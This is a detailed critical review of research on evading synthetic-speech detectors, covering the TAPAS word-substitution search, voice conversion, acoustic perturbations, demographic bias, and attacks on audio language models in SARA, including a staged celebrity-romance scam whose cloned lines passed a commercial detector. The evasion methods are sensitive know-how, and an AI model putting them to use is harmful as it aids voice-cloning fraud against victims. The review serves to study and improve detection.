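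The other study, *What You Read Isn't What You Hear* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), shares two authors with *SARA* and introduced TAPAS, the rewording method that *SARA* uses. It tested the detectors AASIST-2, RawNet2 and CLAD, the last of which Wu and colleagues trained to withstand altered audio. The nine voices were four from Kokoro, four celebrity clones made with Coqui, and one male voice from F5, a newer cloning system.

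Detection rates differed much less between voices here. Before rewording, AASIST-2 caught from 85.5% of clips for a clone of Donald Trump to 98.9% for a clone of Oprah Winfrey. RawNet2 ranged from 83.2% for Kokoro's American female voice to 100% for three of the male voices. CLAD's lowest figure, 83.3% for Kokoro's American male voice, is probably an error. It averages three runs at 99.8% and one at 34.0%, although the original clips should have been the same in all four. Without the 34.0% run, CLAD's range is 93.2% to 99.8%.

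Part of this consistency comes from the design of the experiment. Many neural networks standardise their internal signals with averages stored during training. Nguyen and colleagues replaced these with averages from a small separate set of the new synthetic speech, until accuracy passed 90%. An operator who has no samples of the forger's chosen voice cannot do this, so the TAPAS figures probably understate how much accuracy would vary between voices in ordinary use.

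### Are female voices better at passing as real?

The TAPAS study concludes that rewording works better with female voices than with male ones, across detectors and text-to-speech systems. The table gives the study's attack success rates by voice, in per cent, averaged over four ways of choosing the replacement words.

| Voice | AASIST-2 | CLAD | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro, British male | 58.1 | 54.7 | 1.1 |
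| Kokoro, British female | 67.1 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Kokoro, American male | 58.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Kokoro, American female | 64.6 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Clone of Donald Trump | 69.9 | 37.3 | 11.4 |
| Clone of Elon Musk | 22.5 | 36.9 | 0.1 |
| Clone of Taylor Swift | 82.0 | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Clone of Oprah Winfrey | 20.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| F5, male | 62.2 | 91.6 | 21.5 |

The claim holds for five of the six Kokoro pairs. The exception is CLAD with the British voices, where the male voice did better by 18 points. The claim has only weak support among the clones, where the women's average success rate was less than 5 points above the men's against every detector. Against AASIST-2, Taylor Swift's clone had the highest success rate of all nine voices and Oprah Winfrey's the lowest, a gap of 62 points between two women. CLAD's worst result was against the man's voice from F5.

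*SARA* seems to provide only weak support for the claim. The models detected the female Kokoro voice less often than the male voice with the same accent in 17 of 20 comparisons, but all 20 used the same two female and two male voices. The results are good evidence about those four voices, but four are too few to generalize reliably to women and men. If one female voice happened to have better training data, that would affect all ten comparisons involving it.

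Earlier research does not settle whether detectors work better on male or female voices. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites one study, with equal numbers of men and women, that found higher accuracy on female voices, and another in which six detectors rejected real male speakers more often than real female ones. These results concern different errors, and a detector that catches more fakes in the voices of one sex could also reject more real speakers of that sex.

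A reliable test would need dozens of synthetic voices of each sex, all reading the same scripts, made with the same synthesiser and trained on similar amounts of data. It would also include real speakers of both sexes and test the detectors as their operators use them. The analysis would count each voice rather than each clip as one observation, because a thousand clips of one woman provide little evidence about other women. The test would also have to vary the speech used to train the detectors.

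### Who is in the training data

In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 detectors, each on one of the 32 generators in ASVspoof 5, and varied the mixture of training speech from all female to all male. One group of detectors used features from WavLM and the other used a spectrogram.

The WavLM detectors trained only on women had an average equal error rate of 2.8% on women and 4.7% on men. Those trained only on men had a rate of 5.1% on women and 2.8% on men. Detectors trained on all the speech from both sexes had a rate of about 2.2% on each. Across the training mixtures, the sex with less training speech had the higher error rate for 31 of the 32 generators. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since none of them adjusted the mix of sexes in their training data.

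The error rate for women was 1.1% with all the female speech and three quarters of the male speech, but 2.2% with the last quarter of the male speech added. More data should not double the errors, so the partial mixtures may have differed from the other runs in some other way. Fursule and colleagues also acknowledge that speakers probably appear in both the training and the test clips, which makes the test easier than a real one.

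Bias by sex was also small compared with the detectors' overall error on generators absent from their training. On those generators, the WavLM detectors had equal error rates of 30% to 32% for both sexes, and the gap between the sexes averaged 1.5 to 2 points.

The gap depended heavily on the generator. It was 6.8 points for a pretrained version of YourTTS and 0.03 points for a version trained from scratch. Fursule and colleagues attribute the difference solely to pretraining. But the two versions come from parts of ASVspoof 5 with different speakers, so the voices may also have contributed. Two voice converters were among the five generators with the most unequal results, and Fursule and colleagues suggest that conversion preserves signs of the source speaker's sex.

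In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a pool of six datasets. All five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had higher equal error rates for women than for men. For wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, the rates were 25.7% and 18.3%. But all five trained on CodecFake, a set of speech from neural codecs, had higher rates for men, by up to 4.7 percentage points.

El Kheir and colleagues blame the imbalance in the training data, since 80.9% of the clips in CodecFake have female voices. That explanation fits the second result but not the first. The ASVspoof 2019 training set has 12 women and 8 men, so by the same reasoning its detectors should have done better on women. The two datasets also differ in their generators and recordings, and only a controlled comparison like that of Fursule and colleagues can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the number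 of women.

Differences between languages were larger. With detectors trained on CodecFake, equal error rates differed by 25 to 31 percentage points between the easiest and hardest of 23 languages. German was hard for all of them, with rates of 29% to 36%. Irish was easy for two encoders, at about 6%, but very hard for a third, at 43%. The available voices and generators also varied by language, so these comparisons do not measure the effect of an accent.

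### How tightly a detector groups one voice

The TAPAS study also looked inside the detectors for an explanation of why some voices resist rewording. *Audio encoder similarity* measures how close together a detector's embeddings, the vectors it computes from clips, lie for one voice. If $e_i$ is the embedding of clip $i$ and there are $N$ clips, then

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(e_i, c)$$

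The vector $c$ is the centre of the group, and the similarity is the average cosine of the angle between each clip's vector and $c$. If two clips have vectors of equal length that are 60 degrees apart, $c$ lies 30 degrees from each and the similarity is 0.87.

Nguyen and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a detector would call a reworded clip bona fide. The coefficient for audio encoder similarity was −0.90. Among measures of how the words or the sound had changed, the largest coefficient in magnitude was −0.35, for the share of words replaced. Voices whose clips were tightly grouped were therefore much less likely to get past the detector, plausibly because a detector that represents all clips of a voice alike reacts little to a change of wording.

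But this is a correlation, and the evidence for it is weaker than the number of clips suggests. The regression covers many thousands of clips, but the measure has only one value for each pairing of a detector and a voice, so three detectors and nine voices give 27 values. If the regression treats all clips of one voice as independent, the published standard error of 0.011 is much too small.

Tight grouping and resistance to attack may also have a common cause. If a voice has an obvious fault, the detector may place every clip of it far on the synthetic side of the boundary. The clips would then lie close together and be hard to push across, but their closeness would not be the reason. The measure also does not record which side of the boundary the group is on, so a detector could group a voice tightly among real speakers and miss nearly every clip. A detector that gave all speech the same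 embedding would score a perfect 1 but could not tell synthetic speech from real.

To test for a cause, researchers would have to change how tightly a detector groups voices and then repeat the attack. Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026) did something close to the first step in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*. They gave a detector a second task, identifying the speaker. One version learned to do this well, which made clips of the same speaker group together more clearly. In the other, they reversed the training signal for that task, so the encoder learned to discard the speaker's identity and the groups disappeared.

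The equal error rate over four test sets fell from 7.41% for the original detector to 6.53% for the version that learned the speaker's identity and 6.13% for the version that discarded it. Tight groups are therefore not necessary for good detection in general. However, both versions did slightly worse than the original on ASVspoof 5, and the version that discarded identity had more training because it started from the other version's trained weights. Dao and colleagues also did not test reworded speech, where tight groups might still help.

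### Voice conversion as an attack

Some researchers have designed voice converters specifically to fool detectors. *Time Domain Adversarial Voice Conversion for ADD 2022* (2022), written for an audio deepfake competition, adds a final processing step to the converted speech. This step slightly reduced sound quality but made the speech much more likely to pass as real.

Conversion can also make a voice breathy or creaky while keeping the words and, as far as possible, the speaker's identity. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of conversion to both real and synthetic speech. They then trained a large detector based on wav2vec 2.0 to sort clips into four classes: unconverted real, converted real, unconverted synthetic and converted synthetic. The table gives the detector's results on ASVspoof 5, with 2,000 clips in each class.

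| Clips | Real speech taken for synthetic | Synthetic speech taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Not converted | 106 (5.3%) | 38 (1.9%) |
| Converted | 683 (34.2%) | 229 (11.5%) |

Conversion let six times as many synthetic clips pass as real, but it harmed the classification of real speech more. The detector labelled a third of the real speakers synthetic after software made their voices breathy or creaky. These figures come from a single training run, and the detector had been trained on other converted clips, so one without such training might do worse. When trained only on a different dataset, the same detector labelled nearly all the real speech in ASVspoof 5 synthetic, whether converted or not.

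In a related test on a version of the detector that only classified clips as real or synthetic, converting a tenth of the speech in a real clip raised the estimated probability that it was synthetic by 0.3 percentage points on average. Converting half raised it by about 9 points, though the increase varied widely between training runs.

False alarms of this kind matter to people who disguise their voices for privacy, because anonymisation software also changes the speaker's voice and keeps the words. A newspaper checking a recording from an anonymous witness, for example, needs to know whether a person spoke the words, even if software has changed the voice. *A Tandem Framework Balancing Privacy and Security for Voice User Interfaces* (2021) uses a detector of synthetic speech to measure the artefacts that anonymisation leaves.

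Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues argue that detectors should report separately whether the source was human and whether software has processed the speech. Their detector was far better at the second task. It misjudged whether a clip had been converted in only two of the 8,000 clips.

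## Changes of wording before the speech is synthesised

An attacker who needs a particular voice can keep it and reword the script before the software speaks it. *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, by Nguyen and colleagues, introduced TAPAS, a method that automates this rewording with a search program. Of the synthetic clips that a detector had caught, between 0% and 92% evaded it after rewording, depending on the detector and the voice. It is less certain how much of that success comes from the words, because the program makes about 60 recordings for each sentence and keeps the changes that help, so chance and repeated attempts also contribute.

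### How wording reaches a detector that never sees text

Different words contain different sounds and take different amounts of time to say. Text-to-speech software usually works out pitch and timing for a whole sentence, so replacing one word can change the pitch and timing of the others. Many detectors take only about four seconds of audio. The sentences in the TAPAS experiments average 11 words, which take roughly that long to say, so a longer word early on can push the end of the sentence out of the detector's input.

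Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, write the verdict as a sum over speech sounds:

$$P(\text{synthetic} \mid X, W) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \, P(\text{synthetic} \mid X, Z = z_i)$$

$X$ stands for the acoustic features and $W$ for an estimate of which sounds occur. The weight $w_i$ is the share of sound $z_i$ in the utterance, and the last term is the probability, judging by that sound, that the utterance is synthetic. Rewording changes the weights, which matters if some sounds reveal synthesis more than others. Chhibber and colleagues tested this on ASVspoof 2019 by training separate detectors, each restricted to one group of sounds. The equal error rate was about 6.6% for stops such as "p" and "t" and 8.2% for vowels. They attribute the difference to synthesisers reproducing the steady tone of a vowel better than the short burst of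 a stop.

But the mix of sounds probably explains only a small part of the effect of rewording. An 11-word sentence has about 42 sounds, so a word has about four. Suppose the probability that the speech is synthetic is 0.9 judging by stops and 0.7 judging by vowels. Replacing four stops with four vowels lowers the total by 4/42 × 0.2, or about 0.02. Yet in one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a single substitution raised the probability that AASIST-2 gave to "bona fide" from 3.6% to 80.5%. If AASIST-2 works roughly like this sum, most of that jump must come from the other term, which depends on how the software happened to produce the sounds in the new recording.

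Studies also disagree about which speech sounds are most useful for detection. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), whose method compares a suspect clip with a reference profile of the real speaker, found vowels and stops the most useful and affricates such as "ch" the least. In Chhibber and colleagues' tests, affricates were more useful than vowels.

The effect of rewording may depend on the synthesiser and the speaker. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, used gradients to estimate which moments of a clip supported each verdict of a WavLM-based detector. For the vowel in "go", the choice of generator accounted for 13.5% of the variation in how strongly the sound supported a "synthetic" verdict. Pauses accounted for about 25% of the support for "bona fide" with one generator and 7% with another, although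 the detector was about equally accurate on both. The most revealing sounds also differed between speakers. The method finds associations, not causes, but the results give little reason to expect a rewording that works for one voice to work for another.

### Wording in the training data

Detectors might also learn about wording if the synthetic clips in their training data have different scripts from the bona fide ones. Nguyen and colleagues found such a difference in the ASVspoof 2019 training set. In the table, a token is roughly a word, reading difficulty is a standard score based on sentence length and uncommon words, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

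| Speakers | Class | Tokens | Reading difficulty | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Synthetic | 7.85 | 6.27 | 100.1 |
| Men | Bona fide | 7.08 | 6.26 | 96.2 |
| Women | Synthetic | 9.09 | 6.89 | 94.6 |
| Women | Bona fide | 6.92 | 6.60 | 96.2 |

The synthetic sentences are clearly longer but only slightly harder to read. The paper's perplexity figures are inconsistent. In the table, perplexity is higher for synthetic sentences in men's voices and lower for those in women's voices, but a significance test in the same paper gives an overall gap of 27.4, which the table's averages cannot produce.

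The newer ASVspoof 5 also has a mismatch. *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) grouped the dataset's training sentences by content and found that most groups contained only synthetic speech.

Software repeats short clips to fill a detector's input, so a detector could pick up sentence length without recognising any words. It is not known how much any detector relies on cues like this. Chhibber and colleagues tested a detector that received only the estimated speech sounds, using pairs of real and synthetic clips with the same speaker and text. Its equal error rate was 41% to 43%, close to guessing, as expected when the texts match. The same test on ASVspoof 2019, where the texts differ, would show how much the wording helps a detector tell real speech from synthetic, but they do not report one.

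### The TAPAS search

TAPAS attacks a detector $F$ and a synthesiser $G$ together. It starts with a script $T$ for which $F$ correctly classifies the recording $G(T)$ as synthetic. It then searches for a reworded script $\tilde{T}$ that has the same meaning but makes $F$ classify $G(\tilde{T})$ as bona fide. It keeps the same voice and does not process the sound after synthesis.

The search first deletes each word in turn, synthesises the shortened sentence and scores it with the detector. It then ranks the words by how much their removal raises the "bona fide" score. Starting at the top of the ranking, the program tries replacements for each word, synthesising the whole sentence again each time. It keeps the replacement that raises the score most, provided that the new word is the same part of speech as the old one and the new sentence is close enough in meaning to the original. To meet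 the second condition, the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings must reach a set minimum.

The program needs the detector's scores but not its weights. It used an average of 58 to 67 queries per sentence, depending on the synthesiser, which took 11 to 84 seconds. Ranking the words in an 11-word sentence takes about 11 queries, leaving around 50 for trying replacements.

The ranking is approximate because deleting a word also changes the length and intonation of the rest of the sentence. The new score reflects those changes as well as the loss of the word.

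Nguyen and colleagues took 1,439 English sentences of at least ten tokens from VoiceWukong, a dataset for testing detectors. They ran 108 experiments, one for each combination of three open detectors, nine voices and four ways of finding replacements. The table gives the results for AASIST-2, averaged over the nine voices.

| Method | Source of replacements | Attack success rate | Similarity of meaning |
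|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Synonyms from a lexical database | 41% | 93.5% |
| BAE | A language model that fills in blanks | 53% | 92.2% |
| BERTAttack | A language model that fills in blanks | 61% | 92.7% |
| TextFooler | Words with similar vectors | 69% | 88.6% |

The method that changed the original meaning most did best, and the method limited to listed synonyms did worst. A looser standard gives the program more replacements to try, so the ranking may reflect the number of attempts as much as the kind of word.

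The check that a reworded sentence keeps its meaning is also weak. In a simulated fraud described below, the program changed which organ the supposed patient's cancer was in, and replaced a word meaning "at once" with one meaning "briefly". Both replacements keep the part of speech, and both sentences presumably passed the similarity check. A fraudster might not care which organ is named, but both changes alter the meaning, so the published success rates are for a somewhat easier task than rewording a sentence faithfully.

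### Results on open detectors

The attack success rate was above 60% for 9 of the 27 pairs of detector and voice in the previous section's table, and below 12% for 7. CLAD had the highest rate, although it was trained to withstand altered audio. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording depends on both the detector and the synthesiser. Their results suggest that it also depends on the cloned voice, because rates differed greatly between clones made with the same software.

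These rates come from a fixed threshold. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the scores of real and synthetic speech for AASIST-2 and the Kokoro synthesiser, and found an equal error rate of 32.7% with the original wording and 42.9% after rewording. The increase of about 10 points is serious, but it looks less severe than the average attack success rate of 62% on the same synthesiser.

The starting figure of 32.7% shows that the scores of real and synthetic speech overlapped heavily before TAPAS changed any words, so many synthetic clips may have needed only a small change in score to pass as real. AASIST-2 detected more than 90% of the original Kokoro clips after the recalibration described in the previous section. If those classifications came from the same scores, the threshold must have been strict enough to reject at least a third of the real speech.

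### Results on commercial detectors

Commercial detectors charge for queries, so Nguyen and colleagues used only 100 sentences for each test. They used TextFooler to generate the replacement words. For each synthesiser they chose the voice that the detector caught most often before the attack. The two products appear under the pseudonyms API-A and API-B. The table gives the percentage of synthetic clips caught before and after rewording.

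| Synthesiser | API-A | API-B |
|---|---|---|
| Coqui | 100 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| F5 | 99 → 70 | 100 → 100 |
| Kokoro | 100 → 74 | 100 → 100 |
| OpenAI | 95 → 32 | 100 → 96 |

The paper's abstract gives API-A's worst result as a fall from 100% to 32%, but its results table starts at 95%. The attack success rate is 63 out of 95, or 66%. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 75%, which is still far too high for a product people rely on.

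API-B classified most real speech as synthetic, which helps explain why it looks almost immune to rewording. In a separate test on VoiceWukong, it correctly classified only 28.1% of the bona fide clips, a false rejection rate of about 72%. A reworded clip therefore has to score higher than most real clips to be classified as real.

Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because API-A rejected 37% of real speech and was still easy to fool. API-B's scores may also react less to a new recording. Testing this would require setting both products to reject the same share of real speech and then repeating the attack.

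Nguyen and colleagues also staged a conversation based on a real fraud, in which a scammer posing as Brad Pitt took more than $800,000 from a French woman. They used ChatGPT to write the script and F5 to synthesise the scammer's lines in a cloned voice. For each of the five lines they show, API-A's "bona fide" probability was below 1% before rewording and between 58% and 90% afterwards. The researchers picked these examples, so the success rates in the table are a better guide to how often the attack works. They concede on their project page that the successful wording can be slightly unnatural or ungrammatical.

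### Features that go with success

The logistic regression in the previous section includes how tightly a detector groups recordings of one voice, as well as features that describe the change from the old recording to the new one.

Attacks succeeded more often when the acoustic distance between the two recordings was greater. A program measures this distance by stretching and squeezing the spectrogram of one recording in time until it fits the other as well as possible, then adding up the remaining differences. Distance had a coefficient of 0.21, which means that each extra unit, on the scale used in the regression, multiplies the odds of a "bona fide" verdict by about 1.23. Success therefore depends at least partly on how much the sound changed, as expected, since the detector receives only sound.

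Clips with a larger share of words replaced were less likely to pass (coefficient −0.35). Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that heavier rewording makes a clip less likely to fool the detector, but the search method may produce the same pattern. TAPAS is designed to find the smallest change that works, and the software toolkit it builds on normally stops once the detector's verdict changes. An easy sentence of 11 words might pass after one replacement, or 9%, while a difficult one of the same length still fails after four, or 36%. Failed clips would then have more replaced words even if every replacement helped a little. Replacing a fixed number of words in every sentence would remove this problem.

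In the regression, rewordings that were harder to predict, harder to read or longer to say were more likely to pass as real speech, although these associations were weak (coefficients of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.07). If detectors had learned to associate complex wording with synthesis, these rewordings should have been less likely to pass. Nguyen and colleagues still suggest that the gap in the training data may have created the weakness, but the direction of the effect counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

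They tested the explanation more directly by retraining two detectors on the clips in ASVspoof 2019 whose scripts occur in both classes. For Kokoro's British male voice, the attack still succeeded on 36% of clips against AASIST-2 and 47% against RawNet2. The earlier averages for that voice were 58% and 1%, respectively, so matched scripts may have helped AASIST-2 but did not help RawNet2. The comparison is rough because the matched training set had only 4,400 clips instead of about 25,000, and a detector trained on so little data could be fragile for other reasons. Even so, the attack can evidently work without a difference in wording between the classes.

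Two other coefficients, for each detector's F1 scores on synthetic speech (3.13) and bona fide speech (−2.59), are much larger but mean little. Nguyen and colleagues see them as evidence that a detector's initial bias makes it vulnerable. But with only three detectors, two scores plus a constant can fit any differences among them, whatever the cause. The positive coefficient is also odd, since it would mean that detectors better at recognising synthetic speech are easier to fool.

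### Wording, chance and search effort

A successful TAPAS attack combines new words, a new recording and the choice of the best result from many, and only the new words are a linguistic change.

In a preliminary test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced one random word with a synonym in each of the 1,439 sentences, synthesised both versions and ran AASIST-2 on them. The one-word changes caused the detector to misclassify up to 5.7% of clips, or about 82. The full search achieved rates of 41% to 69% against the same detector, so most of its success must come from choosing words by their effect on the score, changing several words, or trying many times.

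Even the 5.7% should be compared with a baseline, because AASIST-2 missed between 5% and 10% of the Kokoro clips in the main experiments before any rewording. A random synonym should also turn some missed clips into detected ones, but the number is not reported.

The missing comparison is to synthesise the same sentence again without changing it. Many synthesisers use random numbers, so two recordings of one script can differ in timing, pitch and fine detail. Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues (2026), in *FoeGlass*, treat the recording made from a script $u$ as a random variable and define the script's score as an average over the possible recordings:

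$$F(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G(u))\right]$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score for one recording. A script with a high average passes reliably. TAPAS normally scores each candidate on a single recording, so it can keep a word because that recording happened to score high.

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance into a large success rate. If each new recording has an independent chance $q$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $n$ passes is

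$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 64%, close to AASIST-2's actual average of 62% for Kokoro voices. With $q$ at 5.7%, it is 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because a clip that scores near the threshold flips easily, while one far below it may never flip. The calculation shows only that a very small effect per attempt, from words or from chance, could produce a high success rate after 50 attempts.

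Some synthesisers produce nearly the same recording each time they read a script, which removes chance variation between recordings. Even then, the attack may have little to do with language. A new word would change the details of the sound much as a new random seed does, in a way that nobody can predict from the word's meaning or difficulty.

FoeGlass provides some evidence that the script itself matters. Its program has a language model write scripts, synthesises them, and gives the model each script's score so that it can adapt the next one. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that this feedback raised the share of clips that passed as real in 22 of 24 combinations of detector and synthesiser, compared with scripts written without it. For one detector trained on ASVspoof 5, the share rose from 17% to 74% with the VITS synthesiser, even though the detector's training data included VITS speech.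 For another detector and a different synthesiser, it rose only from 4.2% to 4.9%.

These rates count every clip rather than the best of many attempts at one sentence, so repeated tries cannot inflate them as they can with TAPAS. Also, if success depended only on luck in the recording, knowing which earlier scripts had passed would not help in writing new ones.

But Dehdashtian and colleagues let their model change the topic, length and style without keeping the meaning of any original script, which is a much larger intervention than replacing a few words. When the model received feedback, it was told to write scripts that would pass as human speech, but without feedback it was told only to write natural text. It was also told to make only small changes after a success, so many of the successful clips may be variations on a few scripts.

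A fair test of TAPAS would compare three methods, using the same number of queries for each: synthesising the original sentence repeatedly, replacing random words, and running the full search. It would then synthesise each winning sentence several more times to see whether it still passed. If most did, the success would be due to the new wording; if few did, it would be due mostly to chance differences between recordings. A person could also read both versions aloud. If the detector's verdict changed for the human voice too, it would be responding to the words rather than to faults in the synthesiser.

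Testing detectors on human readings would also show whether their sensitivity to wording harms real speakers. TAPAS changes only synthetic clips, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for false alarms. They mention non-native speakers, whose unusual wording could affect a detector much as a deliberate attack does, but make it mistake real speech for synthetic.

### *Turing's Echo* and human listeners

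A rewording that fools a detector might also make a human listener more or less suspicious. In *Turing's Echo*, Nguyen and Le (2025) built a game to study this. A player rewords a sentence, Kokoro speaks it, and AASIST-2 estimates the probability that the speech is synthetic. The player tries to lower that probability while keeping the meaning, and competes with a program doing the same. The game can highlight promising words and suggest synonyms, and its three difficulty levels limit how often the program may query the detector.

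Nguyen and Le give two examples in which changing one word lowered the detector's estimate of the probability that the speech was synthetic, from 91.2% to 6.4% in one case and from 82.8% to 0.9% in the other. But their two-page paper describes a demonstration and reports no results from players or listeners. The demonstration also has players judge the detector's response more than their own, because the screen shows the detector's probability next to the recording. A listening study would have to hide that figure and ask people whether each version sounded real.

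Wording may matter to listeners. The listener survey that Nguyen and colleagues use in *SARA* found that people notice missing hesitations and speech that sounds scripted. A stilted synonym could make a sentence pass the detector but sound more scripted to a person. The TAPAS experiments did not measure this effect, and Nguyen and colleagues call for user studies of whether the altered sentences sound unnatural or arouse suspicion.

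## Acoustic and linguistic attacks compared

Only one study appears to have run both kinds of attack on the same detectors. In *SARA*, which first appeared in January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues report that linguistic attacks fooled audio language models 61.73% of the time, compared with 47.38% for acoustic attacks. They also found that rewording did less damage to the models' written explanations, which would make it harder for a human reviewer to notice. Both results are tentative because the two attacks started from different clips and used different amounts of information from the detector, and the order reversed when the models learned from a different set of explanations.

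### The models and the two attacks

The five models are those in the earlier table of detection rates by voice: Granite, Audio Flamingo 3, Gemma-3n, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4. Nguyen and colleagues trained two versions of each on ASVspoof 2019. One outputs only a verdict, while the other first outputs comments on six aspects of the speech: prosody, disfluency (pauses and fillers such as "um"), speed, speaking style, "liveliness" (breathing and other signs of life) and audio quality.

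ASVspoof 2019 has no written explanations, so the researchers created some, starting with a batch written with help from a commercial language model. They trained Qwen2-Audio on that batch, had it write three explanations for each training clip, kept the most consistent of the three and repeated the process. After three rounds they had 25,108 explanations, which they acknowledge may suit Qwen2-Audio better than the other models.

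For the acoustic attack, they adapted alterations from *CLAD* and grouped them into three recipes, with settings drawn at random.

| Recipe | Alteration | Range of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | White noise | 15 to 25 dB |
| | Wind, rain, coughing and other everyday sounds | 5 to 20 dB |
| Time and pitch | Stretching without a change of pitch | 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 or 1.1 |
| | Moving the speech in time, with the end wrapping round to the start | 0.1, 1 or 2 seconds |
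| Shape and space | Volume | 0.5 to 2 times the original |
| | Fades | Up to half the clip |
| | Echo | Delay of about 0.06 to 0.13 seconds |

The recipes do not match the paper's definition of an attack, which gives noise level, pitch variance and voice profile as examples of settings. The "Time and Pitch" recipe does not change the pitch, so the acoustic results do not show how pitch changes affect detection. The voice profile does vary, but in the linguistic attack, which uses four Kokoro voices, so the linguistic average depends on which voices the researchers used.

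The linguistic attack is TAPAS, which tries replacement words and keeps those that raise the detector's "bona fide" score. Nguyen and colleagues used its TextFooler variant because it had done best in their earlier tests. They do not describe selecting the strongest acoustic alteration in a similar way.

### Success rates by model

The headline rates cover the versions that give reasons, and the table breaks them down for four models. The last two columns show the share of all clips whose verdict the attack changed from right to wrong, calculated as the success rate times the model's accuracy before the attack. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three acoustic recipes or the four voices.

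| Model | Acoustic success | Linguistic success | All clips, acoustic | All clips, linguistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 45.7 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 31.1 |
| Granite | 49.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 36.8 |
| Phi-4 | 46.1 | 52.6 | 41.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-3n | 49.1 | 82.8 | 38.0 | 61.6 |
| Average | 47.7 | 54.7 | 41.0 | 43.7 |

Unlike in the overall results, acoustic attacks succeed more often than linguistic ones against Qwen2-Audio, by 14 points. The two are nearly level for Granite. Gemma-3n is far more vulnerable to linguistic attacks, and Audio Flamingo 3 must be too if the headline rates are plain averages over five models, because its rates would then be about 90% for linguistic attacks and 46% for acoustic ones. Without Audio Flamingo 3, the average gap between the two attacks is 7 points instead of 14.

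The gap shrinks again, to less than 3 points, when the count includes all clips, not just those the model had classified correctly. By this measure, both Granite and Qwen2-Audio are more vulnerable to acoustic attacks.

The choice of measure matters even more for the versions that give only a verdict. Across the same four models, linguistic attacks had an average success rate of 65.8%, compared with 35.6% for acoustic attacks. But the linguistic attacks overturned the verdict on 35.3% of all clips, almost the same as the 34.9% for acoustic attacks.

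The difference comes from voices that the models already missed, such as the American female voice for Granite and Gemma-3n. Attacks on both models have a reported success rate of 100% for that voice, and the average gives these rates the same weight as a rate from a voice that the model caught every time. Audio Flamingo 3 caught none of the clips in that voice, so the attack success rate would be zero divided by zero.

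Counting all clips also has a flaw, because an attack cannot cause an error on a clip the detector already misclassified. A low success rate may mean that the attack is weak or that the detector was already wrong about many of the clips.

### Differences between the two tests

TAPAS used feedback from the detector, with about 60 queries per sentence in the earlier experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The acoustic attack picks its settings at random, without querying the detector. If a random alteration fools a model 47% of the time, at least one of two independent draws would fool it 72% of the time, and at least one of five would fool it 96% of the time. Real draws are not independent, but a few extra attempts could still close a gap of 14 points.

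*FoeGlass* shows how much a search can add. For one detector and the XTTS synthesiser, Dehdashtian and colleagues found that 2.24% of clips passed as real when the language model writing the scripts got no feedback from the detector, and 80.72% passed when it did. Feedback may not account for the whole increase, but even half of it would be well above the 14-point gap in *SARA*'s headline result.

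The two attacks also started from different clips. The acoustic attack altered recordings from ASVspoof 2019, the models' training dataset, while the linguistic attack used new speech from Kokoro, which was not in that dataset. These models can misclassify unfamiliar recordings even without an attack. On In The Wild, a dataset collected outside the laboratory, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio was 37.2% accurate and Gemma-3n, when giving reasons, was 55.4% accurate. Part of the success of rewording may therefore come from starting with speech that the models already classified poorly.

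The acoustic test also seems to have included bona fide speech. An early version of the paper describes choosing examples of successful acoustic attacks on both real and synthetic recordings. Granite's scores also suggest this. When it gave reasons, its accuracy was 96.1% on the full ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, where nine clips in ten are synthetic, but only 82.1% on the unaltered clips of the acoustic test. Its F1 scores imply that it recognised about 68% of bona fide clips and 99% of synthetic ones. At those rates, its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each would be about 84%. The same calculation works well for Qwen2-Audio, less well for Phi-4 and not at all for Gemma-3n, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

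If the acoustic test did include both classes, the two success rates measure different things. TAPAS is designed to change a verdict of "synthetic" to "real", so it would succeed 100% of the time against a detector that called every reworded clip real. Random alterations have no target verdict. A detector that called every altered clip real would still be right about the bona fide ones, so with equal numbers in each class the attack's success rate would be about 50%, the same as if the detector guessed at random. Of the twelve acoustic success rates for models that give reasons, eleven lie between 44.8% and 54.2%. These models may have been doing little better than guessing, in which case the acoustic attack did about as much damage as an untargeted attack can.

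A forger succeeds only when the detector accepts a synthetic clip as real. The figure for acoustic attacks may also count real speech that the detector rejected as synthetic, so it may not measure the forger's chance of success.

### The second dataset

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second dataset, and the ranking reversed. Acoustic attacks succeeded about 58% of the time and linguistic attacks about 31%, averaged over four models. This 27-point gap is nearly twice as large as the one in the headline result.

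Audio Flamingo 3 wrote new training explanations this time, but the recordings seem to be the same. That makes the reversal more striking, because different voices or background noise in new recordings could have favoured one attack. Here the main difference was in how the models had learned to describe speech, and that was enough to change which attack did better.

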